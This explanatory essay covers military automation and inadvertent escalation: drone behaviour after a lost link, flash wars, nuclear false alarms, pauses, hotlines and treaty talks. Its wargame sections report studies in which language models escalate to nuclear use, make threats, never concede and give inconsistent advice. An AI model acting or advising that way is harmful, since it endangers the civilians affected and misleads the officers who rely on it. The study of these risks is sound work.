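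US Central Command has since tightened its reviews. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, as The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. Maven still can't correct the official databases. Reviewers may also come to rely on the new warnings and pay less attention than before to targets without one. The Pentagon could measure this by planting known bad records in exercises and counting how many its reviewers catch.

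### What a weapon does when it loses its link

Remote human control also depends on communications, which can fail without enemy action. A global Starlink satellite outage left US Navy uncrewed vessels adrift off California and halted their operations, according to Federal Times.

Suppose the airfield also has an armed drone that hunts the trucks from which the enemy launches attacks. When it stops hearing from its operator, it could do one of four things:

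| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The base gets the drone back | An enemy can send it home with a jammer and ambush it on a predictable route |
| Loiter | The mission can resume if the link recovers | It burns fuel and is easier to shoot down |
| Disarm | It cannot attack the wrong target | An enemy can end the attack with a jammer |
| Continue | Jamming the link does not stop it | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians appear or a ceasefire begins |

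Returning also requires working navigation. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that specialists had jammed its link, then used false satellite signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody has independently confirmed the Iranian account.

Designers can combine the choices. The truck hunter might lock its weapon immediately, circle for three minutes in case the link recovers, and then fly home. This is a sensible default when the attack can be delayed. "Continue" is easier to defend for a weapon seconds from a target that an operator has already selected, especially if aborting could drop it on a village.

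No design can make a weapon both reliably recallable and immune to interference with its link, because a recall order has to reach the weapon and an enemy can try to block it. If the weapon attacks unless it is told to stop, jamming prevents the operator from stopping it. If it attacks only while it keeps receiving permission, jamming stops the attack. Programming the weapon to identify why it lost the signal does not reliably solve the problem, since a jammer, a hill and a broken radio can all have the same effect.

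Designers can still choose how long the weapon may act on its last permission. If the truck hunter flies at 50 metres per second and disarms after 60 seconds of silence, it can travel up to 3 km beyond the point of last contact while armed. Allowing ten minutes would make brief jamming much less effective but would extend that distance to 30 km. Limits on area and number of shots matter most during this interval because the drone can enforce them without a link, although the area limit depends on accurate navigation. When contact returns, the operator should have to confirm the target again, because a truck that was alone ten minutes earlier may now be parked beside a bus.

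## How automated systems escalate a conflict and how to detect it

Inadvertent escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that neither side's leaders decided on. For example, a weapon may attack the wrong target and the other side may retaliate. This can happen without automation, but automated systems add to the danger because they act before anyone can catch a mistake, and because the other side has to guess whether a person gave the order.

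### Routes to a wider conflict

Suppose the fictional airfield lies near a border, and a hostile neighbour has automated missile launchers on the other side. The battery's classifier might label the neighbour's unarmed survey drone as an attack drone, and an interceptor would then destroy it. A spoofed signal could lead to the same launch. In either case, the launch would look like an unprovoked attack to the neighbour.

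The two sides' machines can then react to each other. The neighbour's radar detects the interceptor, and its launchers automatically fire at the site that launched it. The airfield's armed drone, which hunts launch trucks, attacks the launchers. Every machine has followed its rules, and no leader on either side has yet heard about the survey drone. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a common worry about such "flash wars", a term that recalls the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. CNAS, another Washington think tank, warned in 2021 that if combat became too fast for people to control, they might be unable to manage escalation and would find the war harder to end.

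A third party could also trigger the automated systems deliberately. A militia that wanted the two states to fight could fly one cheap drone over the border and let the automatic defences escalate from there. It would not have to defeat either system, since both would be working as designed. Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, asks how non-nuclear states and armed groups might use AI to put pressure on nuclear powers in this way.

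Leaders may also mistake a machine's act for a decision by the other government. If the airfield's government says the launch was an error, the neighbour has little reason to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. Releasing the battery's logs would help, but would also show an enemy how to defeat the battery.

Escalation can begin with software that controls no weapon. Staff might ask a language model to compare possible responses to an attack. If the model tends to recommend force and the staff tend to accept its advice, the response will be stronger than they would have chosen on their own.

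### Two sides that answer each other

A simple model shows when such a chain of replies grows and when it dies away. Each side answers with a fixed multiple, *r*, of the force it has just received. If the first attack has a force of *F*, the force after *n* replies is:

F × rⁿ

One exchange consists of a reply from each side, so force changes by *r*² per exchange. If both sides answer with 1.2 times what they received, ten exchanges give:

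1.2² = 1.44 times per exchange

1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 times after ten exchanges

An attack with five missiles would lead to one with about 190. If each side instead responds with 0.9 times the force it received, the force falls to about 12 percent of its original level after ten exchanges and keeps shrinking.

The multiple can exceed one even if neither side wants escalation. Suppose both intend to reply in kind, but each overestimates the other's attack by 20%, perhaps because its sensors count decoys as missiles. Each then responds with 1.2 times what it received, and each has good reason to think the other is escalating.

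One side's restraint can be enough to stop the growth. If the two sides respond with different multiples, the fighting fades when the product of the multiples is below 1. For example, if one side responds with 1.2 and the other with 0.8, the product is 0.96, so the fighting slowly fades.

A person can intervene only if the systems respond slowly enough. Reacting to a warning light takes a person about a quarter of a second, but the battery's operator needs eight seconds to check a single track.

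| Time for each reply | Time for ten exchanges | What a person could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (automatic jamming) | 2 seconds | Press a button, without checking anything |
| 2 seconds (automatic launch when radar detects a launch) | 40 seconds | Check five tracks |
| 10 minutes (a commander approves each reply) | 3 hours 20 minutes | Contact the other government |

With automatic launches, force has already doubled by the time the operator finishes checking the first track.

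Real conflicts are less regular than this model. Launchers run out of missiles, leaders change their minds, and one missile aimed at a capital matters more than twenty aimed at empty desert. The model is still useful for testing. A program office could simulate the battery's launch rules against its best estimate of an enemy's rules and check whether the product of the two multiples exceeds one, which a test of the battery alone can't show.

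### The nuclear false alarms

The best evidence on how people handle false detections comes from nuclear warning systems. Three times between 1979 and 1983, officers had to judge within minutes whether a reported attack was real.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet strike | Software simulating an attack reached the live displays | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
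| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Numbers that jumped from 2 to 200 to 2,020 missiles | A computer fault put stray 2s into messages that should have contained zeros | Satellites and radars showed no missiles, and the displays disagreed |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | The attack looked too small, and ground radar showed nothing |

In 1979, at least ten American fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off in response to a false alarm, without the president aboard, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Early press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, because the simulation had somehow moved from a test into the regular display and engineers could not reproduce the failure.

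The best record of the 1980 false alarms is *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. On 3 June, less than two minutes after the first false display, the Strategic Air Command told bomber crews to start their engines. At one point the Pentagon's screens falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed. The false numbers never appeared at the warning centre that supplied the data, because its screens received information by another route. Engineers installed a software fix, but it failed to catch the same fault three days later.

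The Pacific Command's launch of its airborne command post on 3 June shows how an alarm can spread through procedure alone. Brown explains in his memo that the command acted because senior officers elsewhere had convened a conference to assess whether the threat was real, though the National Security Archive calls the reason for the launch mysterious.

Soviet forces might have detected such precautions and responded with their own. When journalists asked the Pentagon at the time whether this could set off a "chain reaction" between the two warning systems, an official would not rule it out. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter that the 1979 alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

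In 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet bunker that monitored the warning satellites when they mistook reflections for five American missiles. His training had taught him to expect a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense to him. He also doubted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. His reasoning depended partly on luck. Forden points out that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles, the Soviet Union might have launched its own.

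In all three cases, officers found the error because they could check a source that did not depend on the faulty part. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension in 1979 also made officers sceptical from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same alarms could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Good outcomes in a few cases are therefore weak evidence that the safeguards were strong.

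### Wargames before 2026

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) described a wargame at RAND in which people played governments that had large numbers of autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve, a signal that an opponent could easily misread. A single game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is. The study recommended evaluating how far each new system, and each new way of using it, could escalate a conflict.

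Researchers then began to use language models as players in wargames. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated, some arms races developed, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

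### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

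At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of crisis games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who ran only games without a deadline would therefore have judged it cautious.

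Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that it would be replaced with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Two of the three model actions that reached all-out nuclear war came from these accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, objects that the accidents could only make an action more extreme. Real accidents sometimes weaken an attack, as when a missile fails to launch, so the design probably overstates how much accidents escalate a crisis.

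The scoring may matter more. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. A model playing to win therefore had a strong incentive to escalate.

### Later experiments with different results

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave two AI players a border dispute, free choice of moves and no set goal, and both found ways to avoid war. Giving one side extra tactical nuclear weapons made no difference. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the goal or the model's own tendencies mattered more.

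The language a model reasons in can change its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. In a version where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93 percent. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese and the rest of the prompt stayed in English, the rate was 37 percent. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

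The largest experiment produced much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent. The combined rate of threats and use was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States.

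The answers also varied when a question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

The results of 95 percent and 2 percent are less contradictory than they look, because Payne counted whole games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be:

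1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent

The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way each side responds to the other's last move.

### Whether simulated play predicts real advice

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and the private discussions in which officials are more doubtful rarely appear in training data.

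This is a strong objection to using the games to predict wars, but a weaker defence of using models as advisers, since anyone assessing an advisory tool needs to know how the model behaves. A more serious problem for that assessment is that the tool a headquarters uses will have its own instructions, documents and software, and may behave differently from the model in the experiment. Newer models may also behave differently. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run by language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, but supports using such games to stress-test the models.

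A person also decides whether to act on the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less likely than similar members of the public to trust the algorithm too much or too little. This is encouraging, but the survey took about 12 minutes and nobody was in danger. It also tested only advice about identifying a target. Advice about whether to retaliate is harder to check because there may be no right answer.

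The experiments suggest that staff could test the airfield's planning tool by giving it the same crisis several times, with and without a deadline, and with the two countries' names swapped. If its advice switches between waiting and attacking, they should not rely on a single answer.

### Indicators to watch

Detecting escalation means noticing a change in the pattern of events, since each event may look reasonable by itself. For the airfield, the useful indicators might be:

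| Indicator | Warning sign | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Force used compared with force received | The ratio stays above one for several exchanges | Operations staff |
| Time between replies | It falls below the time a person needs to check one | Battery logs |
| Targets that only one sensor detected | Their share of launches rises | Battery logs |
| Place and type of target | The first attack across the border, or on people | Operations staff |
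| The neighbour's routine activity | Training flights stop without explanation | Intelligence staff |
| Displays at different headquarters | They show different numbers | Duty officers |
| Advice from the planning tool | Recommendations of force become more common | Planning staff |

The battery's operator can see only two or three of these indicators. An officer at a higher headquarters has to compare them all, and should not also be running the battle. That officer needs a record of normal activity to interpret a ratio or a number of flights.

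Analysts can compare data too late even when they have it. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders, Soviet aircraft stopped flying. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, the halt had lasted a week before American intelligence raised its first indicator, a photograph of armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany. An American general wrote that "the absence of flying could always be explained". The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported that a later review for the president concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

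Comparing displays is easier. After the 1980 alarms, the Pentagon kept voice circuits permanently open between its warning centres so that duty officers could quickly ask one another what their screens showed.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 track in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector is right 99 percent of the time about hostile and harmless tracks alike. A million tracks contain 100 hostile ones and 999,900 harmless ones:

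Real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of alarms that are real: 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1 in 100

Only one alarm in 100 is real, though someone who hears that the detector is "99 percent accurate" could easily assume that 99 are.

Requiring independent detectors to agree helps enormously:

| Detectors that must agree | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Hostile tracks missed |
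|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 1 |
| Two | 98 | 100 | About 50% | 2 |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% | 3 |

Using several detectors brings no improvement if they share a fault. In June 1980 several command centres displayed an attack, but all of them received data from the same faulty computer. Checking a second screen therefore could not reveal the error, but checking a radar with its own connection could.

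The share of alarms that are real also depends on the situation. If an attack begins and 1 track in 10 is hostile, about 92 percent of the same detector's alarms are real. A crew that has learned in peacetime to ignore them will then be wrong, which is why Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. It is just as dangerous if officers expect an attack in a tense week and believe every alarm, even though hostile tracks may be no more common than before.

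This suggests using different thresholds for different responses. A single alarm is enough reason to turn a camera towards a track or wake a commander. Firing across a border should require agreement between independent sources. Even a precaution needs some care if the other side can see it.

### The case that automation reduces escalation

Automation can also calm a crisis, partly by keeping crews out of danger. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that the roughly 150 deaths he had been told to expect would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have found it much harder to hold back.

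The drawback is that governments may take more risks with machines. Suppose a state retaliates for half of its lost crewed aircraft but only 1 in 20 of its lost drones. Each drone loss is then less likely to lead to retaliation, but the state will retaliate more often overall if it loses more than ten times as many drones as it would have lost crewed aircraft.

Automation may also give leaders more time to decide. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), writing about conflict in space, argued that AI could strengthen deterrence by helping leaders assess threats faster and more accurately. Machines also avoid the error made by the crew of the Vincennes, who misread correct data under stress. But commanders can use the time they save to strike faster instead of thinking longer, and the pace of the 2026 strikes on Iran suggests they often will.

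The argument is strongest for purely defensive weapons. If the battery stops three-quarters of an attack and the government replies only to the damage that gets through, it replies with 0.3 times the force of the attack instead of 1.2 times. Even if the neighbour still replies with 1.2 times the force it receives, each full exchange cuts the force to about a third of its previous level. In approval mode, most of a large raid would get through, and the damage could push the government into a larger reply.

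The benefit depends on where the interceptors go and what the machines are allowed to attack. Automatic interception over the defender's territory reduces the damage that its leaders feel they must retaliate for. Automatic attacks on launchers across the border add to the damage on the other side, so a person should decide whether to make them, even when the battery defends itself automatically.

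## Ways to halt escalation

Armed forces can interrupt an exchange of fire at several points, with measures ranging from a software lock that acts within a second to a treaty that takes years to negotiate. The fast measures are crude because they have to work before anyone understands what has happened, while the slow ones give people time to find out whether an attack was a mistake.

### The five-second halt of May 2010

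The best-documented automatic pause comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) summarizes a joint report on the causes by staff of the two US market regulators. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a broad index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

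Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few other buyers remained. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds. During the halt, selling pressure eased and more buyers placed orders. The price then rose from 1,056.75 to 1,097 within three minutes, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010) of the exchange's parent company. The halt worked even though the fund's program, the original cause, kept selling until about 2:51.

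CME Group (2010), the parent company, says the pause led to the recovery. It has an interest in that explanation, but the regulators' timings support it. A single crash can't show how often such a short pause would work. Members of a regulatory advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short if major news were moving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

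Many individual shares kept falling after the halt. Trading firms' own automatic pauses began at different moments, and some firms then withdrew from the market altogether. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, compared the result to a stadium where half the spectators stand and half sit, when everyone could see if they all stood or all sat. Regulators responded with a trial rule that paused trading in a share when its price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes.

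### Why war has no exchange

The Chicago exchange could stop the selling because every order for the contract passed through its computers, every trader had accepted its rules, and it could refuse all orders at once. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of that afternoon's most distorted trades. In a military conflict, no organisation receives both sides' launch commands, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

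An army can pause its own weapons but not its opponent's. A pause may be enough to end a cycle of retaliation, because the other side then has nothing new to answer, but it could leave the army exposed if the attack was deliberate. The army can reduce that risk by pausing only its attacks across the border. At the fictional airfield, the battery could keep shooting down drones over its own territory while software locked the weapon on the armed drone that hunts launch trucks.

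The table lists the main ways to halt an exchange, from fastest to slowest.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Trigger | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause on cross-border attacks | Under a second | A launch near the border, or incoming fire | Software, under rules set by the commander | The enemy attacks during the pause |
| Cap on automated retaliation | Under a second | The number of launches reaches a limit | Software, though a senior officer can raise the limit | Minor attacks use up the cap before the main one |
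| Higher authorisation | Minutes to hours | A request to attack a new kind of target or a new area | The next commander up | Jamming cuts the link, or the commander approves without checking |
| Hotline | Minutes to hours | An incident that one side cannot explain | Duty officers or leaders | Nobody answers, or nobody believes the caller |
| Stand-down | Minutes to days | An order, often after a call or a ceasefire | Commanders on both sides | A unit never receives the order |
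| Incident agreement | Years to negotiate | Any encounter it covers | Governments and their armed forces | A party ignores it, or its wording omits a new machine |

### Caps, approvals and stand-downs

A cap can limit either the size of each reply relative to the attack or the total number of launches. A cap on relative size depends on measuring the enemy's attack, which decoys can make look larger than it is. A cap on total launches is more reliable because an army can count its own launches exactly.

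Suppose an attack with five missiles starts a chain in which each side replies with 1.2 times what it received. Over ten exchanges, the airfield's side would fire about 510 missiles. With a cap of 20 missiles in total, its first two replies, of about 6 and 9 missiles, would go ahead automatically. The third, of about 12, would need an officer's approval. If each reply took two seconds, the officer would receive the request ten seconds after the first attack.

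Requiring more senior approval for each step of escalation brings in people with a wider view. The airfield's commander might approve a strike on a launcher that has just fired, while a regional commander would have to approve any other target across the border, and the government would have to approve anything near the neighbour's capital or nuclear forces. The armed forces also have to decide in advance what happens when jamming cuts off a unit. If authority passes down to the unit, a junior officer gains the power to widen the war whenever the enemy jams communications. It is safer for the authority to escalate to lapse while the unit continues to defend itself.

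A stand-down reduces the readiness of forces that are on alert. Crews take launchers out of automatic mode, lock weapons and move them back from the border. An armed drone that has lost contact will not receive the order and will stay armed until its disarming timer runs out. An enemy could also forge the order unless units authenticate it. Each side may be afraid to go first, so they can proceed in small matching steps, such as withdrawing one launcher each and waiting until radar or satellites confirm the move.

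### Exploiting a known pause

An enemy who knows the rules can plan around them. If the airfield's pause on cross-border attacks always lasts ten minutes, and a launch truck needs six minutes to fire and drive away, the enemy can attack every night without losing a truck to the armed drone.

The airfield could let a commander end the pause early, vary its length, or allow only one automatic pause a day. Keeping the pause completely secret would be a mistake, because a neighbour who doesn't know the silence is deliberate may think a larger attack is coming. A reasonable compromise is to tell the neighbour that the pause exists but not how long it lasts.

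### Hotlines and incident agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their capitals in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. But a hotline helps only if somebody answers, and in February 2023, according to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Calls between duty officers may be easier to arrange, since answering one is not a political concession.

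In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after years of dangerous encounters between their warships. It obliged captains to keep clear of each other, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required advance notice of dangerous activities. The two navies were to review the agreement every year. It did not limit how many ships either side could have. Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards, though better relations in the early 1970s may have contributed.

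In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who have both worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, proposed an equivalent of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems. Their international autonomous incidents agreement would focus on the air and sea, and would aim to prevent accidental escalation and reduce doubt about whether a person had intended a machine's behaviour. The 1972 rules relied on captains who could read a signal and use judgement, so an agreement for machines would have to state its rules precisely enough for engineers to program them.

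Markings and notifications could support such an agreement. A coloured light or radio code could show that a vehicle has nobody aboard, although an enemy could fake it, or attack marked vehicles because this seems less provocative. Some countries already notify others of missile launches. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. In August 2026 the United States and more than 30 other governments issued a *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, but Russia and China were not among them.

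### Checking another country's software

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone's software allows it to fire without approval. Two drones that look identical may differ in a single setting, which a crew could change an hour after inspectors leave. Giving inspectors the code would help them, but it would also reveal how to defeat the weapon. A cryptographic fingerprint of the software could show that nobody had altered it since an inspection, but inspectors would still need to know what the original software did and to trust the machine that calculated the fingerprint.

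Rules about behaviour avoid much of this problem. If an agreement requires drone boats to stay 500 metres from warships, a warship's crew can measure the distance without knowing what software is steering the boat.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement on the subject. It is a political commitment with no means of verification, and the two governments do not appear to have made it binding. It also covers only the final decision, not the information behind it. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people kept control of that decision, but computers gave them false reports of an attack.

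The proposed American ban has the same limit. The Senate Armed Services Committee's text would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, an idea that members of both parties put forward in 2023. It would not forbid AI from choosing nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would, according to the Arms Control Association. The Coons-Reed bill, on which the committee largely based its text, allows another law to create exceptions. The ban will take effect only if the final defence act or another law includes it.

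### The summit in Spain

Governments discussed non-nuclear uses of military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles, ThePrint reported. The non-binding principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the United States was among about 60 countries that had endorsed a more modest document at an earlier summit.

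Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Beijing Daily reporter who wrote that Washington declined because it feared rules would slow its development of military AI and erode its lead. A Chinese newspaper is a weak source for American motives, and the reporter described Washington as refusing "binding" rules, although the principles were not binding.

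### The 2026 UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly had asked the parties to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The convention's expert group adopted its final report on 4 September (United Nations, 2026).

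In October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Russia, the United States and Israel were among the states that opposed a timetable for a binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

The deciding conference began on 16 November and ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker overnight. At about 2 a.m. the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold supports a treaty, but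 the final wording is consistent with this account.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to draw up a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate". Any party can still block binding rules at the end of the talks.

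### Binding limits or voluntary measures

Supporters of binding limits argue that a country takes a risk if it pauses its retaliation and its adversary does not. A treaty would give each side a reason to expect the same restraint from the other, and a way to object before an accident happens. Limits are also easier to agree on before armies depend on a weapon. In 1995, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely.

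More than 70 states, including 66 of the convention's parties, have said they are ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty. The 66 are slightly more than half of the parties, but decisions under the convention require consensus. The supporting states could instead negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines did.

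Those who prefer voluntary measures can point to the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European members that border Russia have withdrawn since 2025. An autonomous weapons treaty might likewise restrain only the countries that least need it, and verification would be harder because crews can change software faster than they can replace mines. Bot Mutiny notes that the United States mostly favours leaving controls to each state under existing law. Officers can also agree on practical rules faster than diplomats can define an autonomous weapon, and can revise those rules as the machines change.

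Practical rules on behaviour are the better place to start for halting accidental exchanges, because both sides can check compliance and each gains from avoiding a war it did not choose. Voluntary measures are still not easy to obtain. The United States and China did not endorse the principles put forward in Spain, even though these required very little. Existing law is a poor substitute for new measures, because it prohibits attacks on civilians but doesn't stop two sides from escalating rapidly while attacking only military targets.

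### A mistaken launch at the airfield

Suppose the airfield's battery is in supervised mode during a tense week. The neighbouring state has told the airfield's government that an unarmed drone will make a survey flight, but wind blows the drone off its route and across the border. The neighbour's missile launchers return fire automatically two seconds after their radar detects a launch. The times below are invented.

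| Time after radar detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The battery's radar detects the survey drone 5 km from the fence |
| 40 seconds | The drone is 3 km away, and the classifier scores it 0.93 for "attack drone" |
| 45 seconds | The battery launches an interceptor. The launch automatically locks the weapon on the armed drone that hunts launch trucks |
| 47 seconds | The neighbour's launcher automatically fires two missiles at the battery |
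| 53 seconds | The operator, who began checking the track at launch, recognises the survey drone and orders the interceptor to turn away, which takes three seconds |
| 55 seconds | The interceptor destroys the survey drone |
| 2 minutes 27 seconds | The missiles destroy one of the battery's launchers but injure nobody |
| 4 minutes | The base commander puts the battery in approval mode, keeps the armed drone's weapon locked and orders it home |
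| 8 minutes | A duty officer calls the neighbour on the hotline and reports one mistaken launch, with no retaliation planned |
| 11 minutes | The neighbour's duty officer confirms on radar that there was only one launch and that the armed drone is leaving, then takes the launchers out of automatic mode |
| 1 hour | Both governments order their forces to stand down in matching steps |
| Next day | The airfield's government shares the launch time and camera pictures, but not the classifier |

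To prevent the first reply, the neighbour would have had to require a person's approval before firing across the border. A hotline call could not have prevented it, because the neighbour's missiles took off eight seconds before the interceptor hit the survey drone. A ten-second delay in the neighbour's launchers would not have been enough either, because the operator's order came too late to save the drone.

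Without its lock, the armed drone might have attacked the neighbour's launchers by the third minute and killed their crews. In the call at eight minutes, the caller would then have had to explain several deaths as well as the loss of a survey drone. The neighbour had little reason to trust the caller's explanation, but it could see on its own radar that the armed drone was flying away.

The flight notification reached air traffic staff but not the battery. If the battery had received it, the software could have held any track near the notified route, allowing for wind, until the operator checked it. This might have prevented the launch. The software should not clear such tracks automatically, because an enemy could announce a survey flight and send an attack drone instead.
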